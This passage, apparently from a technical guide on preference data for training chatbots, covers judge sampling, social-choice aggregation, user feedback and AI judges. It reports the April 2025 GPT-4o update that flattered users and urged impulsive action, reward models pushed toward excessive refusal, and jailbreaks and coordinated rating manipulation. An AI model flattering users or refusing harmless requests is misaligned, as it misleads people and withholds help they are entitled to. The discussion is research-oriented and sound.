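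All these judgments have to come from different people. In the running example, preparing one judge costs about $617, so preparing 3,840 the same way would cost about $2.4 million. A team that wants broad coverage has to accept judges with little training.

But it rarely needs every group's opinion of every pair. Ali and colleagues had about three ratings per reply, far too few to estimate what any group thought of one reply, but they could estimate average differences between groups by combining the ratings of all 1,761 replies. A similar study with 1,000 people judging five pairs each would cost about $20,800 at the running example's rate, or 13 percent of the price of a round. It could show whether older people find the chatbot's replies less helpful, but not which of 10,000 replies they would reject.

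### Choosing what to sample for

Quotas are worth paying for when a characteristic affects people's judgments. A pilot study can identify such characteristics, which will differ between tasks. For the question about the landlord, gender probably matters less than where judges live and whether they are tenants or landlords. For example, a judge who lives somewhere with a 14-day deadline would see nothing wrong with reply B.

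Xu and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from survey research. A team defines the population it wants to serve, sets quotas for groups within it, and recruits through several channels to reach people whom one platform would miss. If a group is still too small, the team can give its judgments more weight, but this works badly when very few people represent the group. If one judge out of a hundred represents a tenth of the users, that judge's habits count ten times as much as they would without weighting, and the sample is only about as precise as 55 people with equal weights.

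A small, trained team is better when the developer has already decided what counts as a good reply and the hard part is recognising one. Checking a legal claim or applying a long safety policy takes practice, and a thousand people who have read the instructions once will mostly add mistakes. Demographic variety matters more for tone, sensitivity and contested subjects, where an untrained person's reaction may be what the team wants to know. Bai and colleagues hoped that variety among their crowdworkers would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset, but they did not compare the two.

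Most teams need both trained judges and a broader sample of people. The trained judges can do most of the comparisons in a round while the broader sample judges a few hundred of the same pairs. If the two groups differ mainly on factual questions, the trained judges are more likely to be right. If they differ on how blunt or cautious a reply should be, the trained judges' instructions may reflect a preference that few users share.

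To make these checks, a team has to know who made each judgment. Jha could not use HelpSteer2 for his comparison because its original release contained only combined scores. Xu and colleagues note that a later version includes the individual scores. Kirk and colleagues linked every PRISM rating to a pseudonymous profile. If older users complain about a chatbot, a team without such records can't tell whether older judges disliked the same replies, or whether it had any older judges.

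## Combining judgments that conflict

Standard training pools all the judges' comparisons and fits one reward model to them, so the preferences of a large minority may have no effect on the chatbot's replies. Even if a team recruits varied judges and records who they are, it may train the same chatbot it would have trained without them.

Suppose judges compare two replies, X and Y, to a question on which people want different things. Group A makes up 60 percent of the judges, and its members choose X with probability 0.9. Group B makes up the other 40 percent, and its members choose Y with probability 0.9. The share of all choices that go to X is

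0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

Under the Bradley-Terry model, X then scores ln(0.58 / 0.42), or about 0.32 points, more than Y. A chatbot that always picks the higher score gives everyone X. If group A made up 45 percent of the judges, X's share of the judgments would be 0.46 and everyone would get Y. But raising group B from 20 to 40 percent of the judges would only lower X's share from 0.74 to 0.58, so everyone would still get X.

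In practice, the penalty for drifting from the original model stops the chatbot from simply picking the winner. At the theoretical end point of training,

odds of X against Y = original odds × exp(score gap / β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. If the original model wrote X and Y equally often and β were 1, the trained chatbot would give X 58 percent of the time, matching the judges. At the 0.02 that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, X would be about 10 million times as likely as Y. Real training stops well short of this end point, but Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that strong optimisation can turn a small gap in scores into a large shift in behaviour.

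### What a pooled score measures

Pooling judgments of more than two replies is a form of voting. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks replies by Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule that scores each reply by its average probability of being preferred to another reply. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and a reward model that can give each reply any score.

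Borda counts are sensitive to near copies. Suppose the judges also see a copy of Y with a needless last sentence, and 80 percent of them prefer the original. X beats each version 58 percent of the time, so its count stays at 0.58. The count for Y rises to (0.42 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.61, which is now the highest, even though most judges prefer X to Y. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) consider this weakness important in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, because chatbots often write several versions of the same answer. A team can remove near copies before training or give them less weight.

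Comparisons also don't record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions and learns from mostly high-income customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students, so the chatbot mentions it less. This slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit of a reply from comparisons alone. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion even for judges whose individual choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

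### Keeping individual labels

A share of 58 percent could also come from judges who all lean slightly toward X. The team can't distinguish this population from the two opposed groups if each judge answers only once, but it can if each judge answers two similar questions. In the two-group example, people would answer both questions the same way 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 51 percent if everyone chose X with probability 0.58. Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe proofs that one comparison per judge cannot show which reply has broader approval, but that two can reveal the mix of preferences if those preferences have a fairly simple structure.

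Many developers discard this information by reducing the judgments on each pair to a majority vote. That removes random errors, but with enough judges it also turns a 58–42 split into a label that records only the preferred response. In MultiPref and HelpSteer2, judges disagreed on more than 30 percent of examples, and research cited by Xu and colleagues attributes fewer than a quarter of those cases purely to error.

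### Predicting a distribution of scores

A team that never recorded who made each judgment can still look for signs of conflict. Suppose both groups rank a compromise reply, Z, between X and Y. Group A chooses X over Z and Z over Y with probability 0.9, and group B does the reverse. In the pooled data, X beats Z, Z beats Y and X beats Y, each 58 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two score differences of 0.32 should add up, so X should beat Y 66 percent of the time. The shortfall suggests that the judges are using different standards.

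Siththaranjan and colleagues use such patterns to predict a range of scores for each reply. One version of their method predicts a mean and a variance, and another predicts a probability for each of several score levels. The following scores fit the example exactly if ties count as half a win:

| Reply | Chance of scoring 1 | Chance of scoring 0.5 | Chance of scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 58% | 0 | 42% |
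| Z | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Y | 42% | 0 | 58% |

Other distributions would fit too, and only more comparisons could narrow them down. This one still shows that people disagree about X and Y but agree about Z. A cautious team can rank replies by a low percentile of their scores instead of the average, and the chatbot will then give Z.

The method also gives r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies. In the example, r² is only 0.03 because nearly all the variation comes from differences between the judges.

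The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's comparisons, half of which judges had labelled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. With the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the conflict without information about which criterion each label reflected. They then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply above a safe one in 25 percent of cases. For the version with score levels, the figure was 32 percent when replies were ranked by average score and 13 percent when they were ranked by the first percentile. This version correctly predicted which reply people found more helpful 66 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model.

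The conflict in this test was between two sets of instructions, which probably differ more sharply than two groups of people do. Cautious ranking is also biased towards replies that nobody strongly dislikes, and those may be bland.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train the chatbot to maximise the average reward of whichever group is worst off. To find the groups, they start with several reward models, assign each judge to the model that best predicts that judge's choices, retrain each model on the choices of its assigned judges and repeat until the assignments settle. They then train the chatbot in small steps, each raising the reward of the group currently doing worst.

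In the example with only X and Y, suppose the chatbot gives X a fraction q of the time. Members of group A get the reply they prefer with probability 0.1 + 0.8q, and members of group B with probability 0.9 − 0.8q. The lower of these two probabilities is highest when q is 0.5, so the chatbot should give each reply half the time. This is true whatever the size of the groups, so if group B made up 5 percent of the judges, it would still get Y half the time. That is reassuring if group B is a vulnerable minority but worrying if it is a few people trying to manipulate the chatbot.

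The method also has to compare scores from different reward models, although only differences between scores from the same model are meaningful. Adding the same amount to all of group B's scores would make the group look better served without changing any reply. A team could avoid this by measuring how much each group's scores improve over those for the original chatbot.

Chakraborty and colleagues first trained a single reward model on the choices of two groups of judges with different preferences, all played by GPT-4. The model predicted one group's choices correctly 70 percent of the time when the groups were equal in size, but only 49 percent when that group was outnumbered two to one. At ten to one, accuracy was 42 percent, worse than guessing. By the minority's standard, a chatbot trained on the ten-to-one data beat the original model in 45 percent of comparisons, while one trained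 with MaxMin-RLHF did so in 60 percent. MaxMin-RLHF was also slightly ahead by the majority's standard, at 58 percent to 55. The test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate could be off by about 14 points, but the minority also did better with MaxMin-RLHF in two other pairs of simulated groups.

An earlier experiment with GPT-2 was an easier test. The majority wanted positive film reviews and didn't care about length, while the minority wanted short ones and didn't care about tone. A short, positive review satisfies both groups, whereas no mixture of X and Y can.

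### Calibrated sets of reward models

Another approach reproduces the split among judges without looking for groups. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a weighted set of reward models so that, for each pair of replies, the combined weight of the models that score one reply higher matches the share of judges who prefer it. In the example, a model that scores X higher would have a weight of 0.58 and one that scores Y higher a weight of 0.42. These weights differ from the group sizes of 0.60 and 0.40 because the method matches people's answers, including the 10 percent that go against their group.

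The researchers fit the first model to the judges' vote shares. They then add models one at a time, each concentrating on the errors that remain, and recalculate all the weights after each addition. On four datasets, sets of two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single model that always sides with the majority, and the gains tapered off at around six models. This comparison doesn't cover ordinary reward models, which can predict a 58–42 split. The split is lost when a chatbot trains on the reward model's scores and gives only the winning answer.

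The researchers suggest training a separate chatbot on each reward model. A system could then show the user replies from several chatbots, combine those replies into one, pick the chatbot that best suits the user, or choose a chatbot at random according to the weights. Random choice may give two people opposite answers to the same question, which could be welcome when they want story ideas but would be confusing when they want advice about a lease.

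### Separate models for groups or users

If the groups want incompatible things, each group can have its own reward model and chatbot. The table shows how often people in the example would get the reply they prefer.

| Method | Reply given | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled score | X always | 90% | 10% | 58% |
| Worst-off group | X half the time, Y half | 50% | 50% | 50% |
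| Calibrated set, chosen at random | X 58%, Y 42% | 56% | 44% | 51% |
| Separate chatbots | X for A, Y for B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Separate chatbots do best here because the calculation assumes that the developer knows each user's group. If the developer guesses the group correctly 80 percent of the time, 74 percent of users get the reply they prefer. If the developer guesses correctly 60 percent of the time, 58 percent of users do, which is no better than pooling.

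Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, proposed saving data by first training a general reward model on preferences that most people share, then adjusting it with a smaller number of comparisons from a particular field. They tested this on business, entertainment, academic work, and literature and art. ChatGPT answered each of 13,000 questions in the style of each field, and the researchers counted the answer written for a field as the preferred one there. This gave them 52,000 comparisons without asking any people, so the study gives little evidence of how many human judgments a real group would need.

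Conitzer and colleagues object more broadly that separate systems can divide people unnecessarily, and that an institution such as a national government may need one system for everyone. They add that systems built for groups with different goals may come into conflict.

### The cost in judgments

Predicting a distribution of scores requires no extra judgments and no record of who made each one. Sorting judges into groups requires several comparisons from each person. In the example, a single choice between X and Y identifies a judge's group correctly 90 percent of the time, and the majority of three such choices does so 97 percent of the time. If only one pair in ten divides the groups, getting three such choices takes about 30 comparisons per person, which cost $125 at the running example's $4.17 each. The 40 judges in that example already make more than 900 comparisons each per round.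 A broad panel whose members judge only five pairs each would be much harder to sort.

Each group's reward model is also trained mainly on its own members' judgments. A team that wants 10,000 usable pairs from each of two groups pays $312,500 per round, instead of $156,250 for one group, and ten groups would cost about $1.56 million. Starting from a general model should reduce this, but it would take a trial to find out by how much.

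Calibrated sets need several judges per pair, although the team doesn't have to know who they are. The four datasets averaged between 3.5 and 10 judgments per pair, and in the largest, the judgments came from models. Using ten judges instead of three would raise the cost of a usable pair from $15.63 to $52.08. But the noise from having few judges adds the same expected error to every set of models, so three per pair can be enough if there are many pairs.

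### When several replies are acceptable

All these methods rely on judgments of which reply is better. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked people which replies they would accept. Each of the 107 prompts, many of them about contested matters such as religion and language, was judged by three of the twenty Malaysian participants. They saw three replies to each prompt and could accept any number of them. On 79 percent of the prompts, at least two replies each had majority support, so choosing a single winner would discard a reply that most of the judges accepted. The researchers give the example of when Malaysia became independent. One good answer is 1957, when Malaya became independent, and another is 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

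Participants accepted 65 percent of all the replies they saw. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. The 79 percent figure therefore shows that people found most replies acceptable. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that the discarded replies reflected distinct points of view.

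Chua and colleagues argue that MaxMin-RLHF and personalised training can also discard acceptable replies, because a method can take account of different groups and still select one reply per prompt. This is possible, but they did not train any models to test it. In the two-group example, the worst-off rule keeps both X and Y in use, but it would give only Z if both groups thought that compromise even slightly better than an equal chance of X or Y. Asking judges which replies are acceptable would at least show the team that Z was a safe choice, and it need not require more judgments. Three judges rating three replies would give nine ratings, the same as the number of comparisons if each judge compared every pair.

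### Choosing a rule

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should treat combining conflicting judgments as a problem in social choice, the study of how groups make decisions. In their example, 23 voters rank three options.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | P | Q | R |
| 4 | P | R | Q |
| 9 | Q | R | P |
| 4 | R | P | Q |
| 2 | R | Q | P |

The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, which puts R first with 25 points, ahead of Q with 24 and P with 20. An instant runoff eliminates R, which has the fewest first places, and P then beats Q by 12 votes to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time. Most voters prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. These majorities form a cycle, so the rule ignores the narrowest one, P's win over Q, and Q comes first. Each option wins under one of the rules, and adding more voters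 would not show which rule is right.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for ranking three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one voter decides everything. A developer that uses a pooled reward model has therefore made a contestable choice of rule, perhaps without noticing. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose openly, for example by asking a small jury to rank the replies to each prompt and combining the rankings by a published rule. They expect this to be fairer and more widely accepted.

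The rule for combining scores also affects how honestly people answer. Suppose one judge thinks a reply deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. If the team takes the average, the first judge can lower the result from 5 to 4 by answering 0. If it takes the median, the result is 6 either way.

Social choice does not require giving every opinion equal weight on every question. For example, the law determines how long a landlord has to repay a deposit, regardless of how people vote. A calibrated set that reproduced a 58–42 split on such a question would give many users the wrong answer. Judges who disagree on these questions are mostly making mistakes, so it makes sense to pool their answers and give more weight to those who know the law. Varied judges still help, because they are less likely to overlook the same thing.

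A similar argument supports a shared standard on safety. Under the worst-off rule, even a small group that wanted instructions for making a weapon could make the chatbot much more likely to provide them. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues accept that people may share a basic idea of safe behaviour, and say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often better on highly sensitive subjects. They also proved that a set of reward models can omit its most extreme members without losing much accuracy. But developers still have to decide which disagreements are about safety and which are about taste, and a refusal that one group finds prudent may deprive another of advice it needs.

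When a chatbot can give only one reply, Xu and colleagues suggest following courts, which issue a binding decision but publish the dissenting opinions. A team can similarly preserve disagreement by keeping each person's labels. If group A later falls from 60 to 45 percent of the chatbot's users, the team can reweight the old labels, find that Y now wins, and retrain without collecting new ones.

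## Using feedback from the chatbot's own users

Users know what they wanted, which paid judges have to guess, and can often tell whether the answer helped. Users also far outnumber paid judges. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post from spring 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in 10,000 of them compared a single pair of replies, OpenAI would collect 50,000 choices in a week, more than the team in the running example buys in a round.

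Users can give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down with one click, but this rates only a single reply. ChatGPT occasionally shows users two replies and asks which is better, producing an ordinary comparison. Some users also write corrections. For example, a tenant might reply that the 14-day deadline in reply B doesn't apply in their country.

Developers can also collect indirect signs, such as whether the user continues the conversation, rephrases the question or leaves. These require no extra effort from users but are ambiguous. A tenant who leaves after reading reply A may have gone to write to the landlord or may have given up.

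### Learning from the next message

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) tested several indirect signs of message quality on conversations with BlenderBot, a chatbot from Meta. The public dataset contains 3.1 million messages from the chatbot and as many from its users, collected between August 2022 and January 2023. For each sign, they labelled BlenderBot's messages good or bad according to what the user did next. They then trained a classifier to predict that label from the conversation so far.

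Without being retrained, BlenderBot wrote 20 candidate replies, and the classifier picked the one most likely to get the desired reaction. Five crowdworkers then compared that reply with BlenderBot's usual one. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons that the classifier's choices won minus the percentage they lost. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, labelled the behaviour in the other columns.

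| Sign of a good reply | Lead | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual BlenderBot) | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies at all | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 5 words | +5.0 | 56.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| At least 5 words, positive or neutral | +8.5 | 60.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
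| At least 5 words, positive | +6.5 | 41.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Only the leads for messages of at least 20 words and for joyful messages were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Part of the improvement may come simply from choosing among 20 candidates, because picking the reply to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability gave a lead of 3 points.

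Selecting for any reply did not improve quality and produced the most controversial messages. Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial messages provoke people into answering. Selecting for joyful reactions halved the share of controversial messages, but they warn that avoiding controversy could also mean avoiding serious subjects. For example, a tenant facing eviction is unlikely to respond joyfully even to excellent advice.

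The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, so each row probably describes about 200 replies. With that many replies, the halving is unlikely to be chance, but the rise in unfriendly replies from 9 to 12.5 percent easily could be. Every sign also led to more replies that sought information, perhaps because people usually answer questions, even when they would rather not be asked.

### Estimating how carefully users choose

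A team can check its paid judges with shared test questions, but it can't decide what its users ask. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose having two models of different quality write the replies. Users who read both replies should usually prefer the stronger model's, while users who click at random will pick it half the time. In their model,

P(user picks the stronger model's reply) = 1/2 + η × (p − 1/2)

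Here p is the share of all people who would prefer that reply, and η is the user's attentiveness, which runs from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone whose choices follow the population's. Over many prompts, p averages to the stronger model's win rate. If that rate is 74 percent and a user picks the stronger model 62 percent of the time, the user's attentiveness is (0.62 − 0.5) / (0.74 − 0.5) = 0.5.

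Fifty choices are too few to measure one user's attentiveness well, since the standard error in this example is about 0.29. The method therefore also estimates how attentiveness varies across all users. It uses expectation maximisation, which starts with a guess at this variation, works out which levels of attentiveness are plausible for each user, updates the guess to match, and repeats until the guess stops changing much. The team then drops the users who seem least attentive.

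In their analysis and experiments, Cai and Li assume that the win rate is known and the same for every user. If the win rate were unknown, a user who picks the stronger model 60 percent of the time could be fully attentive, with a win rate of 60 percent, or have an attentiveness of 0.2, with a win rate of 100 percent. They suggest estimating the win rate by having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen pairs.

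The researchers simulated all 400 users in the experiments. Each user made 50 choices, with a reward model determining the attentive choices and chance determining the rest. The researchers kept the 80 percent of users who seemed most attentive and used their choices to train a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO. The last three columns of the table show how often the trained model beat the original.

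| Models that wrote the replies | Stronger model's win rate | All users | Filtered by estimate | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B for both | 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the same model wrote both replies, users' choices didn't show who was paying attention, so filtering had no effect. A very weak second model makes careless users easier to spot, but users then have to read more bad replies, and their comparisons show less about the current chatbot's faults.

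The simulation did not reveal the method's main weakness because the simulated users all shared one standard. If everyone makes 50 choices and has the same assumed win rate, ranking users by attentiveness means ranking them by how often they pick the stronger model. Someone who picks it only 15 times out of 50 is almost certainly not clicking at random, because random clicking produces a result that low about 3 times in 1,000. They may prefer the weaker model's shorter replies. No value of η in the formula fits such a person, so the method ranks them among the least attentive and discards their choices. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when win rates differ, which would help if the groups separate people by taste.

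### How often users write feedback

Many users don't mention a chatbot's mistakes. In *Learning From Free-Text Human Feedback*, Petrak, Moosavi and colleagues (2023) examined six sets of conversations, four of them between people. They used a program to pick out conversations with wording that resembled a complaint, then checked 600 randomly chosen from the rest and found 58 errors. People ignored 42 of these errors, and only 12 drew a response likely to contain usable feedback.

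This sample excludes the most obvious complaints, so it understates how often people react. For the chatbot that Hancock and colleagues built in 2019, the study also covers 100 conversations with complaint-like wording. Such conversations made up 27 percent of that dataset. When the two samples are weighted to reflect that share, users ignored about 46 percent of the chatbot's errors, objected to another 18 percent without giving details, and gave potentially usable responses to the other 36 percent. But nearly all of the potentially usable responses were requests for clarification, such as "Are you sure?" Users corrected only four of the 138 errors in the two samples.

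Newer studies give different estimates of how common feedback is. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 108 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, used an AI model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people shared in exchange for free access to GPT models. Of these, 17 percent were negative about the previous reply, 1 percent were positive and 82 percent were neither.

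Much of the gap probably comes from how the two studies defined feedback and chose conversations. Liu and colleagues counted a rephrased request as negative feedback, and 74 of their conversations came from an earlier dataset chosen because it contained feedback. Peng and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that about 14 percent of the neutral messages were follow-up questions about the previous reply. Counting those as feedback would raise their feedback rate from 18 to about 30 percent.

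Automatic detection can also miss a lot of feedback. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback in whole conversations, and it found only 36 percent of the messages they had marked as containing feedback. Of the messages it flagged, 39 percent contained none.

### Training on written feedback

Petrak and colleagues trained three language models on the 188 conversations in which they had found errors. When the best of the three also received the user's response as input, its word overlap with the target replies rose only from 55.1 to 55.5 percent.

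Liu and colleagues used far more data and got mixed results. They had GPT-4o-mini write better versions of 20,000 replies that had drawn negative feedback, either with or without that feedback in its input. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new replies. Including the feedback improved scores on short test questions in three of four cases, but lowered them on longer, more complex questions in all four. For Mistral-7B trained on WildChat conversations, the score on the harder test fell from 51.7 to 31.8.

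One explanation the researchers offer is that learning to guess unspoken wishes makes a model follow clear instructions less closely. For example, a tenant might ask about a deposit and say only in the next message that they live in Scotland. A first reply rewritten to use that detail might give the Scottish rules. A chatbot trained on that reply learns to give Scottish rules to someone who hasn't said where they live, when it should learn to ask.

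Peng and colleagues trained a reward model instead. An AI model sorted users' reactions into five levels, from rejection to satisfaction. After dropping the neutral ones, the researchers had 186,000 rated replies on a scale from 1 to 4. These are ratings of single replies, so the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't apply. The reward model instead estimates the probability that a reply's rating is above each of the first three levels:

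score = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, for example, give a score of 2.6.

The larger version, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.7 percent on a test of choosing accurate replies over merely polished ones. The best of the eight conventional reward models scored 62.8. Part of that lead may come from Qwen3, the model it was built on, which is newer than the models behind the other eight. At predicting people's preferences, it was about average. In a better-controlled test, which compared training sets of equal size, the reward model trained on feedback from ten times as many users was consistently more accurate.

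Users' reactions to refusals caused a more serious problem. People often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a harmful request, and a reward model can learn from these complaints that refusing is bad. Peng and colleagues had an AI model look for such cases and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3 percent of the data. In the smaller version of the reward model, this raised accuracy on harmful requests, where the refusal is the better reply, from 28.5 to 90.4 percent. But it lowered accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer is better, from 97 to 72 percent, so the correction also made the model favour refusals too much.

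Praise can mislead in the same way. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a chatbot for complying with a jailbreak, to encourage it to go further. A team that rewards every reply followed by praise would reward these jailbroken replies too.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data.

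Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose a tenant shares an angry letter to the landlord. The primary signal scores a reply that points out the letter's risks 1 point higher than one that praises it, while users' ratings put the praise 3 points higher. If the total reward is a weighted average of the two scores, the flattering reply scores higher once the ratings have more than a quarter of the weight.

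Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't specifically report flattery, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, and its other tests looked good. It released the update because a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

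The trial with users was a poor check on this risk because OpenAI measured its results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. If people like being flattered, the ratings would have encouraged flattery during training and then made it look like an improvement in the trial.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

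OpenAI's account shows that it added the rating signal and that the updated model was more flattering than the previous one, but not how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, wrote that each change "may have played a part", and described user feedback as "likely amplifying" the shift. It reported no test that isolated the effect of the ratings, such as training the same update without them and comparing how much the two versions flattered people. The episode is good evidence that users can approve of a model with a serious fault, but weaker evidence that training on their approval caused the fault.

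### Checks on user feedback

Users who leave feedback may differ from those who don't. Suppose a chatbot satisfies 80 percent of its users, but dissatisfied users rate 10 percent of replies and satisfied users rate 2 percent. About 44 percent of the ratings would be positive. A team can ask a random sample of users for ratings and compare them with the ratings people volunteer. It can also cap each person's share of the ratings, as with paid judges.

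A user who clicks thumbs-down hasn't necessarily agreed to let a company train on the whole conversation. A question about a rental deposit may include an address, the landlord's name and details of the user's finances. Liu and colleagues mention that a model trained on such conversations could leak private information. Users should know what the company will keep and use, and the team should remove identifying details before judges or models read the text.

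People can also try to manipulate the chatbot through their ratings. Estimating how attentive each user is offers little protection, because a coordinated group could rate sensibly on most questions and vote together only when a question is about a particular company or politician. A team can look for sudden shifts in ratings on one subject, especially among new accounts, and have paid judges compare some of the same replies.

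Even users who sincerely approve of a reply may later change their minds. A tenant might give reply B a thumbs-up and discover three weeks later that the 14-day deadline never applied to them. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it did not explain how it would measure this. One way is to ask people some weeks later whether the advice helped. If 5 percent respond, a company would need to send 7,680 invitations to get the 384 answers required for a 5-point margin of error. Those who respond may again be unusual, so the results are most useful for comparing replies that had similar ratings at first.

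## Replacing human judgments with AI judgments

A team can have an AI model compare or rate replies instead of hiring judges or relying on its users. The judgments of this model judge are called AI feedback. The rest of the training works as in RLHF, with a reward model learning from the judgments and the chatbot learning from the reward model.

### How a model judge labels a pair

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) tested reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) at Google, with the company's PaLM 2 models as judges. The judge's prompt had up to four parts: instructions, a few worked examples, the text with its two candidate replies, and a last line such as "Preferred Response=". The model should then write 1 or 2 to indicate the preferred reply. The researchers took the probability the model gave each number and rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 1.

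These probabilities depend partly on which reply comes first, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Suppose the judge gives reply A to the landlord question a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. The label is then 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and the reward model's loss is

loss = −0.7 × log P(A preferred to B) − 0.3 × log P(B preferred to A)

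The loss is lowest when A scores 0.85 points more than B. If the judge gave 0.9 to whichever reply came first, the average over both orders would be 0.5, and the pair would give no information about which reply is better. The 0.7 measures the judge's confidence, not the share of people who would choose A.

Lee and colleagues also had the AI judge explain its reasoning before choosing. With the best prompts, it matched human choices on 78 percent of summaries, 69 percent of helpfulness comparisons and 72 percent of harmlessness comparisons. The smallest PaLM 2 model matched human choices on only 63 percent of summaries. The researchers note that 78 percent compares well with the 73 to 77 percent agreement among people in OpenAI's summarisation project. But they kept only pairs on which the human judge was highly confident, and those are easier to judge.

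### Principles, rubrics and automatic checks

In RLAIF, people write general instructions for judging. Other methods have them write something more specific.

| Method | What people write | What happens in training | Example for a question about deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | Instructions for judging | A model picks the better reply | "Which reply is more helpful and honest?" |
| Constitutional AI | Principles for all conversations | A model applies the principles to replies | "Don't present one country's law as universal" |
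| Rubrics | Criteria for one request | A model checks a reply against each criterion | "Says that the deadline depends on location" |
| Automatic checks | A correct answer or a test | A program checks the reply | "What date is 14 days after 3 March?" |

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. In this method, a model criticises and rewrites its own replies according to written principles, and a model later picks which of two replies follows a principle better. Lee and colleagues point out that Anthropic's reward model learned from a mixture of human and AI preferences, and that the project did not directly compare the two. Principles are useful for conduct that should be the same across many conversations, such as when to refuse a request, but they help less in judging whether a particular answer about tenancy law is complete.

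In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model judge scores each reply against a rubric, a checklist written for the request, and the score serves as the training reward. A rubric that takes a professional 10 hours costs as much as about 250 judgments in the running example, but the team can reuse it for every reply the chatbot writes to that request. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) had the chatbot score its own replies against rubrics. This improved its performance on hard tasks, but the experiments covered only medical questions.

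A checklist can be gamed, since a reply can mention everything on it and still be confusing. *Open Rubric System* (2026) raises this problem for methods that score each reply alone, and adds that such scores are limited in how well they distinguish replies. It proposes comparing two replies directly instead, using criteria adapted to the pair.

Automatic checks are the hardest to game but apply to the smallest share of ordinary conversation. They work for mathematics, code and formatting rules, but can't assess a reply meant to comfort someone who has lost their home. Teams can combine them with rubrics. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that one project got better results by using automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open questions than by using either method alone. Rubrics can also penalise a wrong step in a solution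 that happens to reach the right answer.

### RLAIF against RLHF

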